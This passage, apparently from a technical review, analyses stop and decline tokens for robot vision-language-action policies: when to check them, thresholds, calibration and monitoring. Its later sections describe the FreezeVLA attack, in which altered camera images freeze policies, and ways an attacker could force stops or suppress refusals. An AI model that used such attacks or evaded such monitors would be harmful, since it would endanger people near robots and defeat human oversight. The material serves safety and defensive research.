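Checking only at the first step produces few false stops, and it may be enough when the instruction is plainly harmful. But if the robot opens a drawer at step 40 and finds a child's hand inside, the software no longer reads the token. The first step may also be a poor time to rely on a policy's probabilities. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the probabilities that OpenVLA gave its movement tokens with its success rate in simulation. The match improved sharply from the start to about the middle of the task, then levelled off or got worse. They measured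 confidence in completing a task, and confidence that an instruction is harmful might not follow the same pattern.

Waiting for three stop signals in a row prevents almost all false stops if errors are independent. If errors come in clusters, it lowers the false-stop rate only from 1.1% to 0.9%, because most clusters last at least three steps. It also delays correct refusals. If the policy has an independent 0.8 probability of signaling a stop at each step after a harmful instruction, the robot has stopped by the third step in only 51% of episodes. After six steps, it is still running in 18% of episodes, and an RT-1 task done at human speed may be over by then.

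*SEES* uses this rule to detect completion with a continuous-action policy. Its counter carries over from one action chunk to the next and resets whenever the probability falls below 0.95. After the third signal, the software discards the rest of the chunk. A refusal would also need to discard the remaining actions, since they could still complete the harmful movement.

A policy may also fail to produce consecutive stop signals when it should. Lee, Mahmudova and Desingh (2025), in *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance*, trained a four-legged robot to position itself precisely in front of a chair. At each step, the policy chose a negative, zero or positive value for forward, sideways and turning motion, and two all-zero actions in a row ended the episode. The policies did not reliably produce the second all-zero action even when the robot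 was in the right place, and the robot often drifted past it. The researchers attribute this to variation in where the demonstrations ended. They added a rule that forces a stop when the chair in the camera image lines up with the chair in a picture taken from the goal, but a refusal has no such picture to compare against.

Other completion rules could be harmful if a developer reused them for refusal. In *Structure over Reasoning* (2026), a navigation system ignores stop votes during the first few steps, when it has too short a trail to check them against. A robot that should refuse an instruction needs to act on those early votes.

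Averaging the token's probability over time also smooths out isolated errors, but a long average responds slowly to a new hazard. Suppose the probability of "decline" is 0.02 for 50 steps, then jumps to 0.95 when the hand comes into view. With a threshold of 0.5, an average over the last five steps triggers a stop after three steps at the higher probability. An average over the whole episode takes 54 such steps, or 18 seconds at three steps a second.

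A developer could combine the rules by making the arm hold at the first signal and ending the episode only if the signal persists. A false alarm would delay the robot by a fraction of a second. However, the camera image hardly changes while the arm is still, so the next two signals add little evidence. Rewording the instruction might provide a more independent check. Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, while the robot acted only on the original one. This reduced the mismatch between confidence and success by up to about 40%, but nobody appears to have tried the method with a stop token.

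### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful instructions and also stops more harmless tasks. If $p$ is the probability that the robot should stop, $C_m$ the cost of a missed refusal and $C_f$ the cost of a false one, continuing has an expected cost of $pC_m$ and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$. Stopping is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

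If a missed refusal is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 0.01. This calculation assumes the robot decides only once. A robot that applies such a low threshold at every step has many chances to refuse by mistake.

The right threshold also depends on how rare harmful instructions are. Suppose 1 instruction in 1,000 is harmful, and the policy refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, it correctly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses 999. With more than ten wrong refusals for each correct one, people may start overriding every refusal.

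Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training can reduce both. In chat models, Jain and colleagues found that a refuse token improved this trade-off when the training data included harmless requests that resembled ones the model should refuse.

A developer can set the threshold without assuming that steps are independent by treating each episode as a single observation. The method, conformal prediction, is a general statistical technique that researchers also use to detect robots that are about to fail. Applied to a stop token, it would work as follows. The developer runs $M$ harmless episodes without letting the token stop the robot, and records the token's highest probability in each. To limit false stops to a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, the threshold is the value at position

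$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when these maxima are in ascending order. With 199 episodes and a limit of 1%, $k$ is 198, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. The robot stops only when the token's probability exceeds it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) detects failures with this kind of threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the maxima. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the approach as simple but conservative, since one threshold has to be above the highest peaks anywhere in an episode. *SAFE* (2025) varies the threshold over time. A refusal threshold that varied this way could be higher at stages when harmless episodes tend to look alarming, such as when the gripper passes the stove, and lower elsewhere.

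The limit on false stops holds only if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes for its own failure detector. A threshold set in a tidy kitchen may allow too many false stops in a cluttered one. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added episodes with distracting objects and reworded instructions to a failure detector's training and calibration data. For OpenVLA in simulation, the paper's measure of how well the detector separated failures from successes rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The calibration episodes for a stop token should include the same kinds of variation.

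None of this limits missed refusals. The developer has to measure those separately, on harmful instructions and with hazards that appear at different stages.

### One probability or seven

A probability is well calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Among cases where a policy gives "decline" a probability of 0.8, declining should be correct about 80% of the time. A developer can check this for a single token by comparing its probabilities with yes-or-no labels. Platt scaling, a common correction, fits only two parameters.

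Giving stop examples $w$ times the normal weight in training inflates this probability. The developer can recover the original value, $p$, from the trained one, $p_w$:

$$p = \frac{p_w}{p_w + w(1-p_w)}.$$

A developer who compared the uncorrected probability with a threshold based on costs would stop far too many harmless tasks.

A hold in OpenVLA's format takes seven tokens, so it has no single probability to check. Suppose the six arm tokens for holding still each have a probability of 0.99, but the token that keeps the gripper closed has only 0.30. The average is 0.89, which looks safe although the robot will probably drop the bottle. The product is 0.28, which reflects the danger but covers only one exact sequence of tokens. Neighbouring bins would also keep the arm almost still, and allowing three bins for each arm dimension gives $3^6$, or 729, acceptable combinations.

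Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the worst. Correcting each dimension separately reduced the overall error by almost 20% in some cases, but it takes more work because seven dimensions need fourteen adjustable numbers. The best way to combine the token probabilities also varied by model. The geometric mean had the lowest average error for OpenVLA, while the lowest probability worked best for another policy and the highest worked best for a third.

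Movement probabilities may not carry the right information. In *SAFE*, four ways of combining OpenVLA's token probabilities scored 44% to 54% at distinguishing failed episodes from successful ones, where chance is 50%. A small network using the policy's internal activity scored 70% to 73%. Developers would train a decline token directly on the decision whether to decline, so it would be easier to calibrate, but its calibration would still need testing.

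### Images that freeze a robot

An attacker could try to cause false stops. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered camera images made policies stop responding to instructions. The attack's average success rate was 95.4% against OpenVLA, 73.3% against SpatialVLA and 59.8% against π0. The tests ran in simulation and assumed that the attacker had full access to the model. Random noise, used as a comparison, froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two.

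The outputs behind these figures are unclear. Wang and colleagues write that OpenVLA uses a special "do nothing" token, but they do not identify it, and OpenVLA's published vocabulary has only movement bins. They probably mean the ordinary bin for zero movement. That would help explain why random noise sometimes produced it, since the bin also occurs in normal operation. The end-of-sequence token is less likely because OpenVLA's converter would turn it into a movement near the limit of the range. If the token is the zero bin, a full freeze also requires no movement in the other dimensions, and the 95.4% describes a forced hold rather than a forced termination.

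It is also unclear which version of π0 was tested. The paper describes π0 ending an action sequence with an end-of-sequence token, which fits π0-FAST, the version that outputs tokens. But its appendix lists continuous outputs, which fits the original π0. π0-FAST seems more likely because the attack as described requires a token to target.

The attack on SpatialVLA targeted the end-of-sequence token, so the robot stays frozen only if the policy produces that token every time the software requests another chunk. None of the three results comes from an attack on a token that ends the episode or declines an instruction.

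### A target for attackers and a signal for monitors

A dedicated stop token gives an attacker a single output to target. If the software stops the robot after one stop token, one altered image could end the episode, whereas forcing the robot to hold still would require altering the images for as long as the hold lasts. Requiring several stop tokens in a row would protect against a brief disturbance but not against an image that stays altered. An attacker could also lower the token's probability so that the robot carries out an instruction it would otherwise refuse. A forced stop can also cause harm, for example by leaving a pan over a lit burner.

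An attacker can freeze a policy even if it has no termination or decline token. OpenVLA has neither, and it had the highest freeze rate of the three models. The models differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison whether a dedicated token would make an attack easier.

A decline token would make a forced stop easier to notice. Wang and colleagues warn that a frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished, which delays human help. The token produces an explicit event that software can log with the token's probability, the control step, the instruction and the camera image. If a robot that normally declines 1% of harmless tasks declines ten in a row, an operator has a reason to inspect the camera and the scene.

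A monitor could also test what caused a refusal. While a scripted hold keeps the arm still, the monitor could give the policy the same image with a plainly harmless instruction, read only the stop token and discard any movement. A refusal caused by the original instruction should disappear. If the policy still refuses, the cause is probably in the image and could be an attack, an ordinary error or a real hazard such as a hand in the drawer. An outside judge could help distinguish these, although the one tested on *HazardArena* wrongly blocked about 10% of safe scenes. The robot should stay still until a person has checked, because a monitor that automatically overruled suspicious refusals would give an attacker another way to make the robot move.
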